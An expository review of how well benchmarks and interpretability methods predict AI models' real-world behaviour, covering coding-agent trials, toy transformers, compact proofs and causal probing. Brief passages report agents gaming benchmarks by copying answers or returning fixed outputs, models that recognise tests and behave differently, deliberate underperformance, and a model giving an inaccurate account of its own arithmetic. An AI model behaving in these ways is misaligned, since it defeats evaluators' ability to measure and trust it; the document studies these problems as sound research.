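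Developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helps them, but it does not show that they work faster. Participants in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and some found the work less tiring with it.

### From more code to merged work

Researchers studying companies usually count output instead of timing tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company that had ordered its staff to double their output, and found that the number of pull requests grew. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts are hard to interpret because developers can split one job into several pull requests and AI can write more lines to do the same thing. Splitting does not seem to explain the growth here, since the median pull request written by AI after the order had 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others.

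As more code was written, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate barely changed, but He and colleagues say it reveals little about quality, because the code could have been as good as before or the checks could have become more lenient. Pull requests written by AI received 9% more comments from people and took 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

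Code review can limit how much a team gains from writing code faster. If a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 25, all 20 are merged. If AI doubles the number written to 40 and the reviewers work as before, only 25 are merged, so the team writes 100% more changes but merges only 25% more. A better model would not raise the number merged unless its code were quicker to review.

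Even merged work is not the same as useful software, because a change can pass review without giving users anything they wanted.

### Finding where the gain was lost

An AI system with a high score can still fail to produce useful output because the score is wrong, the job differs from the test, or another step in the work limits output. Better tests would correct a wrong score, but they would not help a team that has too few reviewers.

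Evaluators can check whether a score is wrong by repairing the test, for example with new problems or a corrected grader, and running the same model again. They can also read the agent's logs, which record what it was given, what it did and what it submitted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs revealed such errors. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answer in a later version of the code or had returned fixed answers instead of solving the problem. Others were too low. An overly strict grader had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on one benchmark, and on several others, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures.

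The researchers also examined logs from a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by almost 50% how reliably leading agents succeed five times in a row. Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better benchmarks isn't enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They add that reading logs costs far less than running more tests.

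Researchers can check whether the job differs from the test by keeping the work the same and changing who judges it. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed the same patches that the tests had graded, so the 24-point gap cannot come from harder issues. Some rejections show that the score was wrong, because the patch passed the tests without fixing the issue. Others, such as rejecting a correct patch for its style, show that maintainers require something the benchmark does not measure.

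Logs can show some of these differences, such as an agent ignoring a project's conventions. But the log of a test run ends when the agent submits its work, so it does not show how long a reviewer spent on the patch or whether anyone used the new feature. To study those steps, researchers need screen recordings, timestamps for reviews and merges, and experiments on the organisation. For example, a company could give some teams more reviewers while keeping all teams on the same model. If those teams released more software, review had been limiting their output.

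### What the benchmarks predicted correctly

Models with higher scores tended to write more acceptable code. In the merge study, 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests, compared with 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and newer models also had higher merge rates. Merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. METR says people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

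The developer trials suggest the same thing. Benchmark scores rose between early 2025 and the second trial, and the estimate for the same ten developers changed from the original slowdown to an 18% time saving, although the intervals overlap.

Benchmarks were a less reliable guide to the speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons grew exponentially both on SWE-bench Verified and on their own tasks. For models from 2024, however, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. Part of the difference probably came from the benchmark's time estimates, which were too short for the easiest issues and so made the early models look weaker than they were.

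It is uncertain whether higher benchmark scores predict more finished work at all. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) bases the finding in its title mainly on the share of pull requests merged within seven days and, for upgrades, the number that each developer opened in a week and merged in that time. These measures would miss an improvement that developers used to write better code or work shorter hours. We would also expect this result if reviewing code, rather than writing it, had become the limit on output.

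A better model can also leave people with harder problems to solve. In his note on the limits of time horizons, one of METR's researchers explains that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. He writes that to convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves on tasks of each length.

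## Small networks with equal scores and different internal rules

Several rules can give the same answers to every item in a test, so even an accurate score may not show what a model will do elsewhere. Researchers call this *underspecification* (e.g. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Often one of the rules is a *shortcut*, which relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the tested cases but not everywhere, such as the mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its X-rays.

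Nobody can list all the rules a large language model might be following. But when researchers train a small network on a task they invented, they can write down the candidate rules in advance and find out which one the network learned.

### Two rules for strings of brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as True or False. Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is True if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nested* rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from the left, as in correctly written arithmetic.

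Half of the training strings were like `(())`, which is True under both rules, and half were like `(()(`, which is False under both. A network could therefore label every training string correctly with either rule. The rules disagree about `())(`, which has two opening and two closing brackets, but the second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test.

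Every network scored at least 99% on new strings of the kind used in training. On strings where the two rules give different answers, 66 networks always answered True, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 answered False at least 90% of the time. Only three of those 28 always answered False, as the nested rule requires. Networks with one layer never learned the nested rule, but the training settings did not always determine the outcome. In the most extreme cases, changing only a network's starting values or only the order of its training data changed the share of False answers by more than 90 percentage points.

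Another 18 networks followed a rule the researchers had not planned for. They answered True if the first bracket was an opening one and False otherwise.

| String | Equal-count | Nested | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | True |
| `(()(` | False | False | True |
| `())(` | True | False | True |
| `))((` | True | False | False |

These networks cannot have used the first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer to half of the False ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to override it only on familiar strings.

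An evaluator who considered only the two planned rules might test a first-bracket network on `())(` and mistake it for an equal-count one. If the evaluator used `))((` instead, the same network would seem to follow the nested rule. Testing on a million more strings like those used in training would not separate any of the three groups.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict which rule a network would follow on the new strings by examining how it processed ordinary ones. A transformer contains attention heads, which set how much each earlier symbol contributes to the calculation at a given position. These networks produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers recorded the attention weight each head gave each bracket in the calculation at that marker.

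In the ordinary string `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the third position on. A network that checks nesting has to detect such positions, but a network that only compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets does not. Some attention heads separated these positions from the rest by giving every one of them more attention than any other position, or every one less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

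Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered False to more than half of the new strings. However, about a third of the networks that answered this way had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would have missed them.

The researchers compared this sign with two other predictors. One was a random forest trained on simpler attention statistics, such as the largest weight. The other used only the training settings: the number of layers and heads, and the strength of weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a network was in the nested group.

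| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the outcomes of similar networks are known, a new network's settings predict its behavior better than its internal patterns do. For a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the data, however, the settings were barely better than guessing, while the internal patterns still had some predictive value. In the ADeLe study, the demand ratings had a similar advantage over text-based predictors on unfamiliar benchmarks.

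### An internal sign need not be a cause

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the main-clause rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

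In 59 of these networks, a head attended especially to the main-clause auxiliary in ordinary sentences, and the presence of this pattern predicted the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76. When the researchers removed the pattern, either by spreading the head's attention evenly or by replacing it with the head's average pattern, the networks' average preference for the main-clause rule on the new sentences changed by less than one percentage point.

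In the bracket networks, some hierarchical heads always favoured the positions where closing brackets were ahead, while others switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Both kinds of head were a sign of the nested rule. When the researchers flattened all the attention, networks with the fixed heads followed the rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it, but networks with the switching heads surprisingly followed it *more* closely.

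The researchers found that reversal when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on ordinary strings, removing either type tended to weaken the nested rule. A quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the new strings than on ordinary ones, which may explain the different results.

Changing an internal *cause* of a behaviour changes the behaviour, while an internal *sign* may only occur together with it. A kettle's whistle is a reliable sign that the water is boiling, but removing the whistle doesn't cool the water. Li and colleagues suggest that the switching heads are either by-products of learning the nested rule or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

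A sign is enough to predict what an existing network will do if the network came from training in which the sign and the behaviour go together, but it is a poor guide to changing the network. Someone who strengthened the switching heads to make a network respect nesting might well get the opposite result. Training a network not to show the sign could also remove it while leaving the rule in place.

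A component may play a part even if removing it has no effect, because other components may compensate for its loss. In the bracket networks, flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed many networks' answers to the new strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Testing an intervention only on benchmark items can therefore miss a component that matters outside the benchmark.

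### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The two bracket rules described the training data equally well. Planetary motion, by contrast, has a known law that explains the data and also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On unseen solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

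The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by describing them as ellipses, but he could not explain them. Isaac Newton's law does explain them, as the result of a force

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the forces in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples. Its predictions were poor.

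They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its output. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One depended on a single mass and left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

The comparison model had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The network may have been unable to work out the mass from the orbits, since a light planet's path hardly depends on it. That could explain errors in the size of the force, but it is a less convincing explanation for formulas that ignore distance.

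Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the networks only had to distinguish boards that allowed different moves. Tasks such as working out which player has more pieces require information about the board that the legal moves don't provide, and networks whose predictions depended more on the true board were better at learning such tasks.

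### A reply, and a trade-off

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit network's failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the predicted orbits more accurate.

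Their networks represented different things depending on how many past positions they could use. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. The table shows how well the probe did, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

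Networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. The networks that scored higher on this test therefore tended to fit Kepler's ellipses rather than calculate Newton's force.

The difference could matter after a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that continues an ellipse fitted to 100 positions would make wrong predictions until it had seen enough of the new path. One that calculates the force from the last two positions could predict correctly again almost immediately. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and did not test it. A probe also shows only that the force can be read from the network's activity, not that the network uses it.

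### Proofs from a known mechanism

Researchers who understand a network's whole mechanism can prove how well it performs on every input in a stated set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each network read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

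The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and the network then copies what the head attends to. Given 12, 30, 7 and 31, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and almost all the rest on 30. Given 20, 20, 20 and 21, it puts only 53% on 21, so the margin for error is smaller.

A proof here is a mathematical argument together with the record of a calculation on the network's parameters, and it guarantees a minimum for the network's true accuracy. The amount of computation is a rough measure of the proof's length. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs also counts as a proof, but a very long one. Someone who knows the network's mechanism can check fewer cases.

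| What the proof checks | Computation (FLOP) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Fewer cases, with worst-case assumptions about the rest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that combine the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it must also be right when all four numbers appear. This proof uses about four million times less computation than checking every input and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The shortest proof in the table uses 16 times less computation again, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplified description was closer to what the network did.

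A random sample of 10,000 inputs would estimate the average accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, much closer than the proof's guarantee of 95.3%. Unlike the sample, the proof has no sampling error, and the network is certain to answer correctly on every input the proof covers, including any rare kind that a sample might miss. But the proof leaves up to 4.7% of inputs unsettled, and it doesn't apply to a list of five numbers or to the number 64.

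The proofs get weaker mainly because the network has small, unexplained irregularities, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. They usually add up to about 10, but if their signs are unknown, a proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network at once, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

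### Work since the first compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Two earlier teams had studied networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects, such as swapping two and then rotating three, and disagreed about how the networks work. Proofs based on those explanations gave no useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy. Proofs based on a more complete explanation by Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, and were three times faster than checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

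Until recently, researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the activity of many layers with one shared list of features. The errors were too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, but the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one type.

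Others have tried to prove narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from one input and certify how a transformer's attention behaves under all changes to it up to a certain size. This covers infinitely many variations of that input, but not the whole range of inputs that Gross and colleagues covered. According to the review of related work in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods based on proof or formal verification still work only on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

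Another approach is to estimate a network's accuracy from its parameters, without certainty but also without running the network on examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has published small networks for practising this. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes one with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. A few operations on its parameters gave an estimate that it fails about once in 13,000 inputs. Measuring that rate by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

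The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its internal units calculate, but they could not use this to estimate its accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still describes networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

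Researchers have had more success with networks whose parameters are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method more efficient than sampling for one simple type of network, and identifies trained networks as a key challenge. Training adds structure that random networks lack, and finding it may require a record of the training process.

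### How much carries over from toy networks

These networks are toy models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relied on having clear rules and hundreds of trained models. They also deliberately left out every string that would have separated the two rules. A large language model's training data is far more varied and will rule out many shortcuts that a narrow dataset allows. The share of bracket networks that followed each rule is therefore not evidence of how often large models with equal scores behave differently.

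One counterexample is enough to show that equal scores do not guarantee equal behaviour, and the effect also occurs in larger systems. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, is a set of 140 agents that play Minecraft. All are versions of an OpenAI agent that sometimes killed villagers standing under leaves because it mistook them for tree trunks. The new agents are similarly capable on familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting one of them kills villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some training runs initially differed only in the last binary digit of a single parameter, yet the resulting agents behaved almost as differently from one another as agents trained with entirely different random choices.

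The methods are harder to apply to leading models than the warning is. Li and colleagues could check their internal sign against 270 networks whose behaviour on the new strings was known, whereas a developer of a leading model has only a few comparable models. Individual attention heads also tend to matter less in larger networks. And if researchers can name the competing rules and write inputs on which those rules give different answers, running the model on those inputs is simpler than examining its attention. Internal evidence is most useful when researchers cannot produce such inputs, but they then have to know what to look for without seeing the behaviour, and for full-size language models they have only a partial account of the mechanism.

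## What internal evidence can add for large language models

Researchers who study one large language model can't check an internal pattern against hundreds of similar networks, as Li and colleagues did with the bracket networks. They need another reason to trust the pattern, such as evidence that it causes the model's answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether patterns that cause the answers are better than other signals at predicting which answers will be right after the inputs change.

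They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on five tasks. The model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, say whether a price lies between two limits, name the country a city is in, and answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In the fifth task, it had to pretend, as instructed, not to know the Harry Potter books when given a passage from one.

### Locating a variable by swapping activations

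A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers test which activations matter by recording them on one input and copying them into the network while it processes another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) did this with a network that identifies sounds. It had correctly identified one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. When they copied one early module's activations from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run, the network labelled the rain recording "vacuum cleaner".

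Huang and colleagues wanted a more specific swap, one that changes a single variable in a hypothesis about how the model does the task. Take the sentence "Alice and Bob were working at the shop. Alice decided to give a book to". According to the hypothesis, the model works out that the answer is the second of the two names, stores that position, and then retrieves the name. In "Dan and Carol were working at the bank. Carol decided to give a pen to", the answer is Dan, the first name. If researchers copy the stored position from the Alice sentence into the Dan sentence, the model should output "Carol". If they copied the answer itself by mistake, it would output "Bob".

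They don't know beforehand where the model stores the position, and it is usually spread over many neurons. They therefore use a search method that learns a set of directions in the space of activations. If the rows of a matrix Q are those directions, the swap is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

where r_base comes from the sentence that receives the variable and r_source from the one that supplies it. The formula replaces the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Huang and colleagues adjusted Q on 10,000 pairs of inputs until the swaps produced the answers that the hypothesis predicts. For the names task, the best place was in layers 9 to 12, at the second appearance of the repeated name.

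The hypotheses came from earlier research and vary in how much they explain. The one for MMLU covers only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, which is by selecting an option's position and then outputting its letter. It does not explain how the model solves a problem in algebra or international law.

### Two ways to predict whether an answer is right

The first method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from a set of inputs that the model is known to have answered correctly. For a new input, researchers record the variable, insert it into k of the verified inputs, and count how often the output is the one that the hypothesis predicts:

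score = (number of matching outputs) / k.

Suppose the model answers "Bob" to the Alice sentence. If it reached that answer in the usual way, the stored position is "second", and inserting that position into the Dan sentence should give "Carol". If nine out of ten verified sentences give the expected name, the score is 0.9. If the model reached its answer some other way, the stored position may be unclear or contradict the answer, which lowers the score.

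Huang and colleagues work out which output to expect by taking the position either from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. Taking it from the sentence amounts to knowing the right answer, so only taking it from the model's answer is useful when nobody has the answers. But if the model recalls the wrong country for a city and then uses it in the normal way, every swap will reproduce the mistake and this version will still give a high score.

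*Value probing* takes less computation because it needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a simple classifier to recognise the variable's possible values, such as "first" and "second", from its activations. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A low score means that the activations lie between the usual values or far from all of them.

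Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two others. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own output. The other trains a linear probe on examples of right and wrong answers, using activations from a location chosen without regard to its causal role, such as the last token of the prompt.

### Results on familiar and altered inputs

On inputs like those used to locate the variables, the causal methods had only a small advantage overall. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.999 on the names task, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. On MMLU it was slightly worse than confidence, and on the price task it was worse than the last-token probe.

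The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. In the names task, for instance, they replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, and accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence scores for each.

| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
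|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese poets | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Countries: labels in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Countries: examples all from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: a misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

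Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable and only occasionally competitive.

The advantage could come from the swapping procedure instead of the causal role of the activations. This can be checked because Huang and colleagues also trained the ordinary probe on the causal variable. In the names, price and country tasks, that variable is not at the last token. On all six changes to those tasks, the probe did better on the causal variable than on the last token, by 0.11 on average. When the researchers reworded the names task, the last-token probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing, while the same kind of probe on the causal variable scored 0.67.

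In the country task, counterfactual simulation also outperformed confidence scores when conditions were less familiar. Each prompt gave two worked examples from one country, then a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

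These figures come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. At an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold might catch 85% of the wrong answers and falsely flag 15% of the right ones. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, that threshold would flag 220 answers, 85 of them wrong, and miss 15 wrong answers among the other 780. This would help someone decide which answers to check by hand.

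Unlike the predictions in most of the earlier cases, this one requires researchers to run the model on each new input before they can examine its activations, so it can't forecast success on tasks that nobody has written yet. It also depends on the task's structure staying the same. None of the ten changes required more reasoning steps than the original inputs.

### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a good test of whether a known mechanism predicts performance on harder tasks, because adding digits makes a sum harder. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that several open language models rely on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, rather than on the column method taught in schools. No neuron solves the problem alone, but their combined effect makes the model more likely to give the right answer.

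Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, and another works out from 6 + 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced.

This combination might not work for longer numbers. If the sum ends in 5, the candidates near 95 are 85, 95 and 105, and an estimate that is off by at most 4 is enough to choose between them. For 3,436 + 2,859 = 6,295, the candidates are still ten apart, but the same relative error is about 250 in either direction, which leaves around 50 candidates. The model would need a much more precise estimate or another way to find the middle digits.

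If the model relies only on a rough estimate and the last digit, its accuracy will fall sharply as numbers get longer. Its wrong answers should be about the right size and usually end in the right digit. We could not predict the drop in accuracy or the kind of mistake from a curve fitted to the model's scores on two-digit sums.

But the mechanism doesn't show that the model will fail on longer sums, because the model may use a different method for them. It might call a calculator, or write out the sum column by column. Each step is then an easy sum of single digits, and a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get about 96% of 40-digit sums right. The small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained on addition did not all learn the same method, so the method found in one model may not be typical.

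To predict the model's performance on long sums, researchers would have to know which method it uses. They could find out by disabling the last-digit pathway. If the model depends on that pathway, the last digits of its answers should become unreliable. If they stay correct, another mechanism is producing them.

### Whether predictions need the internals

Voudouris and colleagues call the measurement of capabilities "logically independent" of research into mechanisms. Evaluators can find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails, and within the range they have tested, that level may be all they need to know. The ADeLe study made fairly good predictions for new benchmarks without examining any model's activations.

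Their comparison with engineers who test materials at safe loads shows why the argument is weaker beyond that range. A steel wire stretches in proportion to its load until it reaches its yield point, after which it stretches far more. Measurements below that point don't reveal where it is. Engineers know the limit because they have broken other samples of the same steel. They can do this without knowing the wire's inner structure, so tests on similar systems can sometimes replace a mechanistic model. But a new AI model may differ from its predecessors much more than one piece of steel differs from another.

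Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued that behavioural tests can work for capabilities but not for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The distinction is reasonable because evaluators can find out whether a model can do a task by training it on that task and seeing how far it gets. They can't directly test what it will do when nobody is checking, since the test is itself a check.

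The line between capability and alignment is less clear in practice. A claim that a model lacks a capability assumes that it was not underperforming, which is a question about alignment. Evaluators can also learn a good deal about some unwanted behaviour from ordinary tests, such as how often a model gives harmful advice to typical users. In both cases, evaluators need to be able to reproduce the target conditions.

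When two models behave alike in tests, one may use a robust method and the other a fragile shortcut. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the mechanisms inside AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that without examining those mechanisms, nobody can tell the two apart until one fails in deployment.

That is too strong if the models have only agreed on the tests run so far. Another test may separate them, as the strings left out of training did for the bracket networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. The magnet is an external test that doesn't require examining the structure of the iron.

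Internal evidence becomes necessary when nobody knows which input would reveal the difference between the systems, or when nobody can produce that input. Barez and colleagues say the purposes that most need internal evidence include proving that a model lacks a capability and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. These purposes also require the most complete understanding of the model, because finding and blocking one way for it to do something dangerous does not show that there is no other way.

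Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. A good score from such a model is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Barez and colleagues warn that this behaviour is often hard to detect from a model's outputs and can arise even if nobody trained the model to do it. That is a strong reason to look for internal evidence, but internal evidence gathered only during tests has the same weakness, because the model may compute its answers differently elsewhere.

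### From a located mechanism to an extrapolation

To support a prediction outside the tested range, internal evidence has to establish five things.

| What the evidence must show | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|
| The mechanism causes the behaviour on tested inputs | Change the mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted |
| It is still at work on the target inputs | Test its role on those inputs without using the right answers |
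| No other route takes over | Disable it on the target inputs and see whether the behaviour stops |
| Its failure conditions are known | Predict where errors will begin, then test there |
| The finding applies to the deployed version | Repeat the checks on that version |

Current methods provide their strongest evidence of causation on the inputs researchers have tested. Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain which conclusions different kinds of evidence support. If researchers can predict refusals from activations at some layer, that is a correlation. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they are the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new ways of getting round refusals. Joshi and colleagues find that many papers claim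 more than their evidence supports. In some studies, a probe predicted a behaviour accurately, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

A causal variable can also be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues found that variables generally predicted correctness better when swaps worked more often. But some variables in early layers passed the swap test almost perfectly and were still weak predictors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

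Researchers can use counterfactual simulation to check whether a mechanism is still at work on the target inputs. This partly avoids Steel's extrapolator's circle, because they can compare the tested and target inputs at one stage of the computation without knowing the outcome. So far the method works for short tasks with a known structure. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance when the data change as the main limitation of mechanistic methods. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a set of components that controlled a behaviour on test inputs proved unreliable on different ones.

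It is harder to show that no other route takes over. According to Barez and colleagues, finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over a behaviour, partly because components can compensate for one another. They add that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour by itself or works together with others. Even in the price task, where Huang and colleagues expected the model to compare the price with both limits, it seemed to have an alternative route that skipped the second comparison if the first had already ruled the price out.

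A forecast can remain very uncertain when a known mechanism explains only some of a model's behavior. Suppose a mechanism gives the right answer 90% of the time when the model uses it, and the model uses it on 60% of the target inputs. If we know nothing about the other 40%, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. For small networks, compact proofs can account for everything the mechanism leaves unexplained, but nobody has useful proofs of this kind for large language models.

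Researchers rarely know in advance when a mechanism will fail. Value probing can detect activations that don't match any of a variable's usual values, but only after the model has processed the input. The account of addition goes further by suggesting that errors will begin when the estimate becomes too rough to pick out one candidate. Most tasks have no comparable account. Most methods for tracing a mechanism explain the choice of a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that develops over many tokens remains difficult to explain. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens in one task, so current methods are far from explaining why an agent that completes an eight-hour task fails at a longer one.

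A finding about one model also has to apply to the version people use. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways two models can share a mechanism. In both models, its parts may perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions in the space of the models' parameters. Two models can be similar in one of these ways without being similar in the others.

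Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token in Pythia, a family of open language models. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each trained from different random seeds. In nearly all of them, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. A researcher could therefore expect a new Pythia model to develop such a head, but would have to search the network to find it. These models shared their training data and a general design, and Trott measured only what the heads attended to, which doesn't prove what they do.

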